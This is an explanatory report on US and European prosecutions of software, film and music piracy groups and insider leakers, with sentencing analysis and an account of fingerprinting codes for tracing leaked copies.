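The distinction disappeared as the figure spread. The Register treated the value of the copies as a loss, writing that the group's infringement had cost publishers an estimated $50 million. Officials weren't consistent either. The announcement of Griffiths's sentence repeated the $50 million figure, but in it Fisher accused him of orchestrating the theft of "hundreds of thousands of dollars in copyrighted material". The plea range is the safest of these figures to quote, because the defendants accepted it when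 a higher number would have meant a longer sentence. But it was negotiated, and prosecutors may have accepted a lower figure than they believed was correct.

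## Operations Fastlink and Site Down, and the Sparks case

The FBI ran the next two large operations against the Scene, in 2004 and 2005. Whereas Customs agents had built Operation Buccaneer around one long infiltration, the FBI ran several undercover investigations in parallel and searched the suspects simultaneously. In the second operation, it also persuaded release groups to publish on servers it secretly controlled.

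### Operation Fastlink

On 21 April 2004, police began more than 120 searches for Operation Fastlink in 27 US states and in Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands, Singapore, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The operation grew out of four separate undercover FBI investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces International Internet Piracy Sweep* (2004). Ashcroft (2004), in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General John Ashcroft*, counted 80 searches in the United States, so about a third took place abroad.

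DrinkOrDie had specialised in business software. The Fastlink targets were mostly game groups, including Fairlight, Kalisto, Echelon, Class and Project X, along with the music group Apocalypse Production Crew. Agents seized more than 200 computers. About 30 of these were servers that stored and distributed releases, and one reportedly held 65,000 titles.

Investigators had identified nearly 100 people by then, but they arrested nobody that day. A department spokesman quoted in *DOJ Strikes at Global Online Piracy* said the purpose was search and seizure, after which agents would "see what we've got and work backwards from there". The searches required cooperation from police wherever the computers were. GameSpot's *FBI launches massive antipiracy raids* (2004) pointed out that none took place in Malaysia, China or Russia, the countries the games industry accused of harbouring mass piracy.

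FBI agents in New Haven, Connecticut, ran Operation Higher Education, the largest part of Fastlink. It took 18 months, involved a dozen countries and led to searches of more than 70 high-level targets, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S. Convictions in Largest Ever Multinational Investigation of Internet Piracy* (2005). Three of the defendants pleaded guilty in March 2005. Seth Kleinberg was the Fairlight member who had handled every stage of a release by himself. For Kalisto, Jeffrey Lerman cut games down to fit on a single CD, which also got around their copy protection. Albert Bryndzda built and ran two large servers that both groups used.

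An earlier conviction, in Singapore in August 2004, was one of the operation's first, though the defendant was a customer and the operation was aimed at the first source. The defendant had paid Fairlight members for access to their releases, used the downloads as masters for pirated discs, and got 15 months in prison. Some Fairlight members evidently took money despite the Scene's ban on selling.

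The American cases took years. The Justice Department had six Fastlink convictions by March 2005, 12 by July and 31 by June 2006. It published its last total in March 2009, in *60th Felony Conviction Obtained in Software Piracy Crackdown*. The defendant in that case was Bryan Black, a 30-year-old from Illinois who had removed the copy protection from new games for Kalisto.

Known prison terms were much shorter than the 46 and 51 months that DrinkOrDie's leaders received. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in 2006 that four defendants from an FBI investigation based in Charlotte, North Carolina, got between 8 and 18 months. David Pruett, whom Legends Never Die had recruited to test design software, got the longest term. David Pui, who ran his own distribution server, got 12 months. The other two each got eight months in prison and eight months of home confinement.

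Basamanowicz compiled the sentences of 93 defendants from Operations Buccaneer, Fastlink and Site Down, and fewer than a third went to prison.

| Main role | Defendants | Went to prison | Average prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader or senior member | 11 | 7 | 22 months |
| Site operator | 19 | 9 | 17.4 months |
| Supplier | 16 | 4 | 18 months |
| Cracker | 5 | 0 | none |
| Tester or packager | 2 | 2 | 15.5 months |
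| Courier | 5 | 2 | 4.5 months |
| Not recorded | 35 | 5 | 12.1 months |
| All | 93 | 29 | 16.7 months |

Basamanowicz was surprised that both testers went to prison while no cracker did, since nearly anyone could have replaced the testers. He accepts that two testers are too few to show a pattern. The result for crackers is partly due to how he sorted people, because he counted anyone who held rank in a group as a leader or senior member, whatever else they did. Sabuj Pattanayek, DrinkOrDie's leading cracker, got 41 months, but he sat on the group's council and so would not have counted as a cracker. The figures support only the narrower claim that the few known crackers without rank, including Black, stayed out of prison.

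### Site Down and the FBI's own servers

The FBI followed Fastlink with Operation Site Down in June 2005. *Justice Department Announces Eight Charged in Internet Piracy Crackdown* (2005) reports more than 200 searches in 15 countries for the two operations combined, which leaves roughly 80 searches for Site Down. The Charlotte investigation found targets for both operations.

The best-documented part of Site Down is Operation Copycat, which targeted a cluster of servers in northern California. Agents set up distribution sites and used an informant, known online as "griffen", to persuade release groups to use them. Operation Bandwidth had also relied on a government server, but it caught whoever happened to use it. Because Copycat's informant sought out release groups, the logs were more likely to record people close to the first copy.

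The main site, CHUD, held 11 terabytes of files, and Scene members did much of the work of running it. David Fish, a 26-year-old from Connecticut, wrote its maintenance scripts, supplied hardware and releases, and negotiated with groups to make CHUD one of their sites. Another member gave him $2,962 toward the running costs. Chirayu Patel, who worked on a separate site called VS, wrote a script that automatically copied everything uploaded there to CHUD, so the FBI was also collecting releases from a site it had not set up.

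As in Operation Bandwidth, the government's servers helped distribute pirated works while agents gathered evidence. Between March 2004 and July 2005, Fish enabled the release of at least 68 films and 131 software titles.

The method also gave defendants grounds to dispute the evidence. Prosecutors said that Ali Ghani, the leader of a film group called WastedTime, had uploaded at least 16 films. His lawyer replied that Ghani had only moved existing files between servers at the FBI's request. The lawyer also said that other people used the same account, and server logs can show what an account did but not who was using it.

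Copycat led to 40 convictions. Hundreds of people had connected to the servers, but prosecutors did not charge those they considered minor participants.

### Were the best-connected people the ones who went to prison?

Basamanowicz found records for 32 of the Copycat defendants, and only three of them went to prison. Fish was sentenced to 30 months, Patel to 18, and William Veyna, Patel's partner at VS, to 15. To see whether these three were also the best connected, Basamanowicz drew a network of the 32 people and seven servers, two of which were the same machine at different times.

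He linked a person to a server if, according to court papers, the person had access to it. Each link had a weight of 1 if the person could download without uploading, 2 if they had to upload files to earn downloads, and 3 if they ran the server. The network had 53 links out of a possible 224.

The simplest measure of a defendant's centrality is the share of the seven servers they could reach. Veyna could reach five (0.71), Patel three (0.43), and Fish only two (0.29). Fifteen other defendants could reach at least as many as Fish.

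Basamanowicz then used a program that divides a network into a densely connected core and a sparse periphery. With the weights included, the core consisted of the three prisoners plus Matthew Fong, Phillip Templeton, Johnny Russell and Deston Evans. Without the weights, Fish and Russell dropped out and Ghani came in. The five people who were in the core in either version and avoided prison each got three years' probation and had to pay between about $11,000 and $108,000 in fines and restitution. Veyna and Patel had to pay about $173,000 each.

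These results don't show that judges imprisoned the wrong people. Basamanowicz built the network outward from the FBI's own sites, so members' centrality partly reflects how much they used the FBI's servers. The network also leaves out direct contact between people, although members had to talk to each other to arrange access and bring in new groups.

Other facts explain much of the difference in sentences. The court papers attributed $1 million of infringement to each of the three prisoners, compared with an average of $48,000 for the other five. Fish had also pleaded guilty to distributing technology for breaking encryption, which set a minimum offence level under the sentencing guidelines. Russell's lawyer said his client's only job was to replace old television episodes with new ones. Evans had access to three servers but seems to have contributed mainly money and contacts.

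The cases of Ghani and Fong are harder to explain if the aim was to stop first release. Prosecutors described Ghani as a leader of groups that supplied films before their release. Fong removed identifying marks from films and taught others to do the same. Both were probably closer to the first copy than Evans was, though all three had access to the same number of servers.

### The case for arresting crackers

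Basamanowicz's other analysis more directly addresses who is hard to replace. Cracking takes the rarest skill of the five steps in a release, but police can see only supply and distribution.

Basamanowicz concludes that police should watch suppliers and distributors, whose work is visible, until one of them leads to the cracker, the person who removes the protection. A group that lost its cracker would have to recruit another, which would give investigators a chance to get someone inside. He thinks this would require different priorities but no extra policing or longer sentences.

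He also suggests that software makers use copy protection that appears to have been cracked but causes trouble later. In 1992, a cracked version of the design program 3D Studio seemed to work but slowly corrupted users' models, and the pirates' reputation suffered. A group racing to release first has little time to test for such a fault, and the risk to its reputation might deter it from releasing that maker's programs at all.

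The advice to arrest crackers makes most sense for games and specialist software, where each new protection scheme can take new work to break. It is less convincing for films on disc, because when existing software can remove the protection, the hard part is getting the disc early. Fong was only 18 when he was preparing films for other Copycat defendants, and if he could teach the work, groups could replace him.

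### How Sparks got its discs

The Sparks group allegedly did this for nearly a decade. In *Acting U.S. Attorney Announces Federal Charges And International Operation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said that from 2011 the group's members obtained DVDs and Blu-ray discs from wholesale distributors by lying about why they needed them before the sale date. Umar Ahmad, a Norwegian, and George Bridi, a British citizen, allegedly arranged for discs to go from distributors in Manhattan, Brooklyn and New Jersey to other members, including Jonatan Correa in Kansas.

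Members then used specialised software to remove the protection and uploaded the films to the group's servers. They also posted photographs of the discs in their packaging to prove that the copies came from genuine discs. Prosecutors alleged that Sparks released nearly every film from the major studios this way and cost the studios tens of millions of dollars.

The deception let prosecutors bring charges that had failed in earlier copyright cases. They charged Bridi with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracy to transport stolen property. The wire fraud charge had failed against LaMacchia because he had not deceived the software makers, and the stolen property charge had failed in *Dowling* because infringing a copyright is not stealing goods. Lying to a wholesaler to get a disc looks much more like ordinary fraud and theft. But no court tested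 these charges, because Bridi pleaded guilty only to conspiracy to infringe copyright.

Police arrested Bridi in Cyprus on 23 August 2020 and Correa in Kansas two days later. At about the same time, authorities took dozens of the group's servers offline in North America, Europe and Asia. TorrentFreak, a file-sharing news site, put the number at around 60. An anonymous notice that circulated in the Scene gave a figure of more than 29 sites in 14 countries, mostly in Europe. It also warned members that a chat network many of them used might no longer be safe.

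Correa pleaded guilty and agreed to a guideline range of 12 to 18 months, but the judge did not send him back to jail. TorrentFreak's *SPARKS Piracy Bust* (2021) attributes this to his cooperation, limited role and standing in the community. TorrentFreak reported his sentence as 27 months of supervised release, but the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Extradition Of British National* (2021), reported it as three years and three months, with the first three months in community confinement. Correa also had to pay the Motion Picture Association $54,000. *SPARKS Piracy Bust* notes that pirate releases had almost recovered five months after the raids.

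Bridi's extradition from Cyprus took a year. He told the court that he had no financial motive and had wanted to beat other groups, according to TorrentFreak's report of his guilty plea. In February 2022 he was sentenced to 22 months in prison and ordered to pay $120,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for 27 to 33 months. He had already spent 17 and a half months in jail, according to *British man gets 22 months in prison over global movie piracy* (Stempel, 2022). Ahmad was still at large then.

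### Release-group cases since Sparks

The next prominent target, EVO, was a P2P group outside the Scene. P2P groups usually upload their releases straight to file-sharing sites without going through topsites. EVO was known for leaking screeners, the advance copies that studios send to reviewers and award voters.

Seven film and streaming companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon, complained to the Portuguese police about the piracy group EVO in early 2022. The group stopped releasing films that November. Police had searched several homes in Portugal and arrested the alleged leader, and the FBI helped to shut down servers in the United States, according to TorrentFreak's *Police Confirm FBI-Assisted Takedown of Piracy Release Group EVO*. The charges included computer fraud, money laundering and unauthorised access to the victims' servers. The case against the alleged leader was still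 pending in October 2023, TorrentFreak reported in *UNC3T and INTERPOL Awarded for Taking Down Piracy Group EVO*.

Danish courts have given lighter sentences to individual members. In June 2023 a 41-year-old man who had belonged to a release group for six months in 2020 got a six-month suspended sentence, according to the Danish industry group Rettighedsalliancen (2023). His offences also included fraud and using other people's passwords to copy newspaper articles. In April 2025 a 48-year-old who ran two servers for the Scene was sentenced to 12 months in prison, of which he had to serve four. He had distributed films and series copied from streaming services, including Danish children's programmes, as TechNadu reported in *SuperBits and DanishBytes Torrent Uploader and 'The Scene'-Linked Man Sentenced to Prison*.

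Operation Kratos 2, a larger European operation that ended in April 2026, concentrated on downstream businesses that sell illegal access to films, television and live sport. It led to 29 arrests in seven months and removed more than 27,000 streaming addresses, according to Mann (2026), in *Europol claims major anti-piracy success*.

### The cost of a conviction

The published figures allow only a rough comparison, because they cover searches, countries and offices but not budgets or working hours.

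| | Buccaneer | Fastlink | Sparks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation before the raids | 14 months | 18 months for the largest part | Not published |
| Countries, including the US | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| Searches | About 70 | More than 120 | Not published |
| US offices involved | 25 Customs, 19 prosecutors' | 30 FBI, 42 prosecutors' | Not published |
| Convictions | More than 40 by 2007 | 60 by March 2009 | 2 by February 2022 |

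Buccaneer and Fastlink look similar by this measure. Each involved about two searches and roughly one US office per conviction. Both took years to finish, with Griffiths pleading guilty more than five years after the Buccaneer searches and Black almost five years after the Fastlink searches.

Sparks needed far more international help. American officials made dozens of formal requests for legal assistance to 18 countries and convicted two people. Judging the requests by the number of convictions is somewhat unfair to the investigators, because they also wanted to shut down the servers and the count excludes anyone convicted in other countries. Even so, pursuing a group with servers on three continents clearly took a lot of work.

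Copycat probably took the fewest resources per conviction of these investigations. It relied on an informant and a few servers, and nearly all the cases went through one federal district. The suspects came to the FBI, so agents didn't have to find them. But this method mostly catches people who use distribution sites. Of the 32 defendants in Basamanowicz's network, only one was listed as a cracker, and two others prepared films for release.

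## Prosecutions of insiders who leaked software

Insiders are much closer to the first copy than most of the people Operation Copycat caught. They have authorised access to a work through a job or contract and pass it on without permission. A software engineer or a worker on a disc-pressing line may handle a finished product weeks before any outsider can buy it. This early access makes them valuable to release groups, but few people have it, and the employer usually knows who they are.

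The US Department of Justice said that suppliers were often insiders but did not say how many leaks they caused. The best early attempt to count such leaks covered films.

### Counting insider leaks

In 2003 Byers, Cranor and colleagues tried to work out where the films on file-sharing networks came from in *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*. They took the films that had reached the US box office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003 and removed those that had opened abroad first or had incomplete data, which left 312.

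A program then looked up each film on a website where volunteers listed and checked pirated copies, and found 183 of the films. The researchers downloaded about 5% of each copy, aiming to include the opening, where studios put many of their markings. Viewers graded the picture and sound of 285 playable samples and looked for signs of where each copy came from.

The researchers classed a copy as an insider leak if it met any one of five conditions:

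- It appeared before the film opened in cinemas.
- It showed traces of the editing room, such as a microphone in shot.
- It carried a watermark or text meant for people in the industry.
- It combined a good camcorder picture with sound taken directly from the projector, and appeared before the DVD.
- It plainly came from a DVD or video cassette that was not yet on sale.

By this test, insiders had leaked 220 of the 285 samples, or 77%. Customers who copied discs they had bought seem to have been a minor source, since only 5% of the films already out on DVD had first appeared online after the DVD went on sale.

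The definition of an insider, however, covered everyone who handled a film except the final customer, including critics, award voters, projectionists and shop assistants. The discs that Sparks allegedly got by lying to wholesalers would also have counted as insider leaks, although the people who lied were outsiders.

For most samples, timing was also the only evidence. Only 35 carried a watermark or text marker, and no more than five showed unfinished editing, while 223 were of DVD quality. Byers and colleagues acknowledge that some shops sold discs early, so customers could have made some of these copies. Other errors made the count too low, because the website listed files days or weeks late and pirates could cut out a studio's markings. The study is good evidence that most early, high-quality copies of popular films came from within the trade, but it does not show that studio employees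 leaked 77% of them, and it did not cover software.

### Intel and Microsoft employees in Pirates With Attitude

In May 2000 a grand jury in Chicago indicted 17 people over Sentinel, a server used by the group Pirates With Attitude. Six of them worked for large technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Indicts 17 in Alleged International Software Piracy Conspiracy* (2000).

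Only one of the six, Justin Robbins of Microsoft, was accused of leaking his employer's products. He allegedly supplied Microsoft programs to the group and let its leader, Robin Rothberg, use his name and password to enter Microsoft's internal network. Sharing the password was arguably worse than handing over a program, because it gave someone outside the company an employee's access to the network.

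The other five worked for Intel, and they supplied the group with hardware. Sentinel was short of storage in late 1998, so four of them arranged to send Intel equipment to the people who ran the server in Canada. One assembled the hardware and shipped it at Intel's expense, and another helped get it through customs. In return, they got accounts on Sentinel. The fifth set up servers inside Intel so that other employees could use the pirated software.

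The FBI got into Sentinel through an informant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of Software Piracy Ring Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2002). Agents traced the server to the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec, where its operators ran it without telling the university. Two of the operators began cooperating in March 1999, ten months before the FBI seized the server. It held records of members' uploads and downloads going back to 1996, according to FindLaw's text of the 2003 appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Jason Slater and Christian Morley*. The FBI therefore had evidence against the insiders without having to investigate leaks at Microsoft or Intel.

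Prosecutors charged all 17 with conspiracy to infringe copyright. Robbins, the insider who had opened Microsoft's network to the group, pleaded guilty, cooperated and got seven months in prison. Goldman lists five years' probation for each of the Intel employees, and fines of $2,000 to $5,000 for four of them. Rothberg got 18 months. The longest term, 24 months, went to Christian Morley, a packager who had refused to plead guilty and lost at trial. Almost anyone could have done Morley's job, yet his sentence was more than three times as long as Robbins's. Robbins's cooperation probably explains much of the gap.

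### Two engineers in Operation Buccaneer

Two of the people convicted in Operation Buccaneer had supplied their employers' software to DrinkOrDie. Barry Erickson, a systems engineer at the security company Symantec, gave its programs to DrinkOrDie and another group, RiSCISO, before the programs went on sale. David Grimes, a computer engineer at Check Point, supplied the company's firewall software at least twice. The US Department of Justice reported that Grimes also ran a server with thousands of pirated works. Both cases came out of the undercover investigation of the groups, and both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

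Judges sentenced Erickson to 33 months and Grimes to 37, severe terms for software piracy at the time. According to Goldman, the court cut Grimes's term to 16 months immediately and Erickson's to 15 that November.

Such reductions were normal in Buccaneer. Eleven defendants had received prison terms by November 2003, and at least ten of them later had their sentences reduced for cooperating. John Sankus, the group's co-leader, had his sentence cut from 46 months to 18. Sabuj Pattanayek, its leading cracker, had his 41 months replaced with probation and six months of community confinement. The terms in the government's press releases are therefore longer than the time these people spent in prison, and comparisons that rely on them overstate the penalty for first release.

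### Alex Kibkalo and the French blogger

Alex Kibkalo, a Russian who had worked for Microsoft for seven years, threatened to resign in 2012 unless the company changed his performance review, and it refused. He then uploaded unreleased Microsoft software to his personal online storage and passed it to an anonymous French blogger, according to IT Pro's *Windows 8 trade secrets leaker given three-month jail term*.

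The leaks took place in July and August 2012. CIO reported that Kibkalo leaked updates for Windows RT, an edition of Windows for tablets, months before their release. He also leaked an internal kit for building the systems that check product keys. The kit was probably more sensitive than the updates, since those checks were Microsoft's main protection against piracy.

The blogger exposed Kibkalo by trying to find out whether the code was genuine. The enquiry eventually reached a Microsoft executive, according to PhoneArena's *Former Microsoft employee recently arrested for leaking Windows data, pleads guilty*. Microsoft searched the blogger's Hotmail account, which it hosted, and found the correspondence with Kibkalo. Kibkalo confessed to the company's investigators, and the FBI then received Microsoft's findings.

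By the time prosecutors charged him, Kibkalo had moved to Russia. An FBI agent found a LinkedIn profile showing him working for another American technology company, according to International Business Times' *Former Microsoft Staffer Alex Kibkalo Charged with Leaking Trade Secrets to Blogger*. He would have been hard to extradite from Russia, but agents arrested him in Washington State in March 2014, 19 months after the last leak.

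Kibkalo pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison. He was sentenced to three months, most of which he had already served, and faced deportation to Russia. He had also agreed to pay Microsoft $22,500, but the final judgment did not order the payment, and the judge found he could not afford a fine, according to The Register's *Windows 8 leaker gets three months, booted back to Russia* (2014). Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether an employee with a grudge has the economic intent the offence requires.

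### The search of the blogger's mailbox

Microsoft's search of the blogger's mailbox angered privacy activists, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Former Microsoft employee sentenced to prison after leaking company secrets*. The blogger was a customer who had trusted the company with private messages. Microsoft, which was the victim of the leak and owned the mailbox, ran the investigation and searched the account without a warrant.

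Microsoft at first defended the search. John Frank, one of its senior lawyers, said that the company's terms of service allowed it and that courts do not issue orders for a company to search itself. He promised that an outside lawyer, a former judge, would review the evidence before any future search of this kind. Critics were not satisfied, and about a week later Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, announced a stricter rule. If the company suspected that a customer was using its services to traffic in its stolen property, it would refer the matter to the police instead of reading the customer's messages itself.

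Frank was right that a company needs no court order to search its own servers, but this did not answer the objection. Microsoft could have taken its evidence to the FBI, and agents could have asked a judge for a warrant. Smith adopted roughly this procedure. Going to the FBI would have been slower, but Kibkalo stayed free for a year and a half anyway. The search also worked only because the blogger used Hotmail. A company that didn't run the email service involved would have needed the police.

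### Workers at disc plants

Software companies can at least record who opens a file, but an employee at a plant that presses discs can walk out with the product. Bennie Glover worked at a compact-disc plant in North Carolina and supplied the music piracy group Rabid Neurosis, which prosecutors said had operated from at least 1999 to 2007. The albums in the indictment included Eminem's *Encore* and U2's *How to Dismantle an Atomic Bomb*. The journalist Stephen Witt, who later interviewed Glover, described workers hiding discs behind large belt buckles to get them past the guards.

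As in other release groups, the members' reward was access to other people's files, prosecutors said in court papers quoted by The Register.

FBI agents raided Glover in September 2007. Two years later a grand jury in Virginia indicted him and three others, including the alleged leader, Adil Cassim, on one count of conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Members of Alleged Internet Music Piracy Group Charged with Copyright Infringement*. Glover pleaded guilty and, by Witt's account, served three months in prison.

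A Houston jury acquitted Cassim and another defendant, Matthew Chow, in March 2010, as TorrentFreak reported in *Jury Clears Members of Notorious Music Piracy Group*. This was unusual. Goldman found that only two warez traders had taken their cases to a jury by early 2004, and both had lost. Jurors don't publish their reasons, but the case against Cassim was harder to prove than the case against Glover, who worked at the plant that made the discs. Prosecutors had to connect Cassim to an online identity and to what the person using it had done.

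Steven Hale received a much longer sentence. He worked for a company in Memphis that made and distributed DVDs and Blu-rays, and in 2021 and 2022 he stole discs of films that were not yet on sale and sold them. Someone broke the encryption on a stolen disc of *Spider-Man: No Way Home* and put the film online more than a month before the official disc release. Prosecutors said people downloaded it tens of millions of times. Hale pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement in 2025 and got 57 months in prison. The term also covered illegal possession of a gun, so it is a poor guide to the usual penalty for leaking.

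### An outsider's theft from Valve

The theft of *Half-Life 2*'s source code shows that an outsider can be much harder to find than an insider. In 2003 Axel Gembe, a young German, broke into the network of the game's developer, Valve. The code was on the internet by October, more than a year before the game went on sale. Valve could not limit its search to employees, because the thief could have been anyone with an internet connection. Its managing director, Gabe Newell, asked players for information.

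Gembe gave himself away by emailing Newell and asking for a job. Valve pretended to consider him and interviewed him by telephone, while the FBI hoped to arrest him when he travelled to America. German police arrested him at home first, in 2004, and a German court gave him two years' probation. Gembe said that he had shared the code with someone else but had not posted it publicly. If that is true, he lost control of the code once he shared it with one other person.

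### Why the sentences were short

A theft by an insider leaves few suspects, but the employer still has to notice the leak and investigate them. In the Sentinel and Buccaneer cases, investigators found the insiders by infiltrating the groups they supplied. Kibkalo was found after his contact sought help from someone who alerted Microsoft. These cases suggest that once investigators have a lead, an insider is easier to identify and connect to the stolen work than an anonymous member of a release group. They don't support the usual, broader claim that insiders are easy to catch.

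Apart from Hale, the insiders who supplied their employers' products served at most about 16 months, and Robbins, Kibkalo and Glover got seven months or less. Most pleaded guilty early, several cooperated, and they hadn't made much money. Insiders who sell what they take can expect longer terms. In 2005 Robert Howdeshell got 27 months for his part in a scheme by Microsoft employees to order company software and sell it illegally, though two colleagues got only five months in prison and five of home confinement, the U.S. Department of Justice reported.

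Peter Williams, the general manager of an American defence contractor, was sentenced to 87 months in prison and ordered to forfeit $1.3 million for selling parts of secret hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His case also involved national security, so it is only loosely comparable to Kibkalo's. Still, the sentences seem to depend more on the insider's profit and the buyer's identity than on how far the copy spread.

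None of these convictions took the leaked material out of circulation. When agents arrested Kibkalo, the Windows updates he had leaked had been public for more than a year. Glover was indicted almost five years after the Eminem and U2 albums went on sale. A quick arrest cannot undo a leak, but it can stop the same person from leaking again, which mattered at a plant that had supplied a piracy group for years.

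### Do such cases deter other insiders?

Any larger benefit has to come from discouraging other employees. Criminologists have found fairly consistently that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed this research several times, concludes that making long sentences longer deters little additional crime. Most of the studies concern ordinary crime and policing, so applying them to engineers with access to unreleased software takes some guesswork.

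Goldman doubts that tougher penalties will deter warez traders at all. He argues that they trade for ego and prestige, and that higher risk could make the hobby seem more daring. He doesn't measure this effect, and his argument fits hobbyists better than insiders. Byers and colleagues point out that people in the industry have jobs and therefore something to lose, which is also true of engineers at AI companies.

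The record up to 2004 was poor if the chance of being caught matters most. In a sample covering 18 months, Byers and colleagues found 163 films online before their DVD release. Goldman's list of publicised convictions under the No Electronic Theft Act up to February 2004 includes only two people convicted specifically for spreading pre-release films. One posted parts of a *Star Wars* film. The other, Kerry Gonzalez, posted an unfinished copy of *The Hulk* that came through a friend from an employee of an advertising firm. Markings on the copy helped the authorities trace Gonzalez within weeks, and he got six months of home confinement. As far as the court cases show, neither man worked in the film industry.

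Some insiders probably faced charges under other laws, or lost their jobs without publicity, so the true risk was higher than this comparison suggests. But it would have to be many times higher to give a projectionist or factory worker much reason to worry. Leaks also continued after well-publicised convictions. In June 2005, three years after Erickson and Grimes went to prison, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a worker had admitted stealing pre-release copies of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The earlier cases may still have deterred some insiders, but nobody can measure how many leaks they prevented, if any.

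Losing a career might deter a well-paid engineer more than a few months in prison would, but a leak may not end a career. Kibkalo apparently found work at another American technology company after he confessed to Microsoft and before the FBI arrested him. Employers would probably deter more leaks by making them traceable than by lobbying for longer sentences. Gonzalez was caught quickly because someone had marked the copy, while the plant workers handled discs that were identical to millions of others.

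## Tracing a leaked copy to the person who leaked it

If a thousand people hold identical files, a leaked copy could have come from any of them. To make leaks traceable, a distributor can give each person a slightly different copy and record who received which. Cryptographers call this fingerprinting, or traitor tracing.

### Two versions of every segment

Boneh and Shaw worked out a general method for tracing copies of software, documents, music and video in the 1990s, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. To mark a film, the distributor cuts it into short segments and makes two versions of each, A and B, that look the same to a viewer. Each holder gets a different sequence of As and Bs. Ten segments are enough for 1,024 different copies, and twenty for more than a million. When a copy leaks, the distributor reads its sequence and looks up the holder.

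Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, set two conditions for fingerprinting marks. The marks must not interfere with normal use, so a marked program still has to run correctly. It must also be impossible for someone who holds a copy to remove the marks without risking damage to important parts of the file.

### The actor who lent his award tapes

In the 2003–04 award season, Hollywood studios individually marked each screener tape they sent to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote on the Oscars. That year, for the first time, members had to sign a promise not to copy the screeners or give them away. Carmine Caridi, a 69-year-old actor, signed in October 2003.

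Several nominated films soon appeared online. The watermarks on seven of them led to Caridi, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty* (2004). Caridi admitted sending tapes to Russell Sprague in Illinois, who digitised them and made illegal DVDs. The FBI described its investigation as a month long, but the Department of Justice reported that Caridi had been giving Sprague nearly every screener he received, about 60 films a year, for at least three years. The arrangement probably lasted so long because the watermark was new that season.

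The Los Angeles Times' *Academy ousts actor involved in ‘screener’ flap* reported that the Academy's governors voted unanimously to expel Caridi. Boing Boing (2005) reported that Sprague pleaded guilty in April 2004 to one felony count covering more than 200 screeners and died in jail the following February. Prosecutors had not charged Caridi when they announced Sprague's arrest, but two studios sued him. He never responded to Warner Bros.' suit, and in *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California awarded the company the maximum of $150,000 for each of two films, plus $9,600 in legal fees. With the other studio's award, he owed more than $600,000, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004).

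Caridi said Sprague had put the films online without his knowledge. The court did not examine that claim, because a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true when a defendant fails to appear. The watermarks could not have resolved it either, because they showed whose tapes had leaked but not who had uploaded them.

### When holders compare their copies

Simple marks fail if several holders work together. Suppose one has the sequence AABB and another has ABAB. They can compare their copies, find that the second and third segments differ, and publish ABBB, which neither received. If an innocent third holder received ABBB, the distributor will accuse that person.

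The two colluders' copies agree in the first and last segments, so the colluders cannot detect the marks there, and those marks stay in the leaked copy. Cryptographers call this the marking assumption. A tracing code chooses the number and arrangement of marks so that at least one colluder can be identified however the group mixes its copies.

In Boneh and Shaw's basic code, the distributor numbers the holders, divides the marks into blocks, and scatters the marks through the file in a secret order. The first holder gets B in every block, the second gets A in block 1 and B in the rest, the third gets A in blocks 1 and 2 and B in the rest, and so on. Only holder 5 has different versions in blocks 4 and 5, so a group without holder 5 can't tell the marks in those two blocks apart, and any changes it makes should affect both blocks about equally. If block 5 of the leaked copy contains many more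 Bs than block 4, holder 5 almost certainly took part.

This code is very long because its length grows with the cube of the number of holders. Boneh and Shaw also built a shorter code for cases where at most *c* people collude. Its length grows with the fourth power of *c*, so it is still impractical for more than a few colluders.

### Tardos's shorter code

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the fourth power to a square by choosing the marks at random. Write ε for the chance of accusing one given innocent holder. As Blayer and Tassa restate the code, the number of marks it needs is

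100 × *c*² × ln(1/ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm, and the code rounds ln(1/ε) up to a whole number. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each position in the file, the distributor picks a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each holder gets a 1 at that position with probability *p*, and otherwise a 0.
3. When a copy leaks, the distributor looks at each position where it has a 1. A holder who also has a 1 there gains √((1−*p*)/*p*) points, and a holder with a 0 loses √(*p*/(1−*p*)) points.
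4. The distributor accuses everyone whose total exceeds 20 × *c* × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up as before.

Matching a rare mark adds much more to a holder's score than matching a common one. If *p* is 0.01, only one holder in a hundred has a 1, and a match adds almost 10 points. If *p* is 0.99, a match adds 0.1. An innocent holder's gains and losses cancel out on average. Tardos chose the probabilities so that the colluders' combined score tends to rise no matter how they mix their copies.

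With three colluders and an ε of one in a million, the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 marks, where 14 is the natural logarithm of a million (13.8) rounded up. The distributor accuses anyone who scores more than 840. If there are a thousand holders, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person is less than one in a thousand. The chance of missing all three colluders is below one in 31,000.

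Doubling the number of colluders to six quadruples the length to 50,400 marks, while reducing ε to one in a trillion only doubles it to 25,200. Protecting against larger groups therefore takes many more additional marks than protecting innocent holders. Tardos also proved that no code's length can grow more slowly than this, so later researchers could reduce only the constant of 100.

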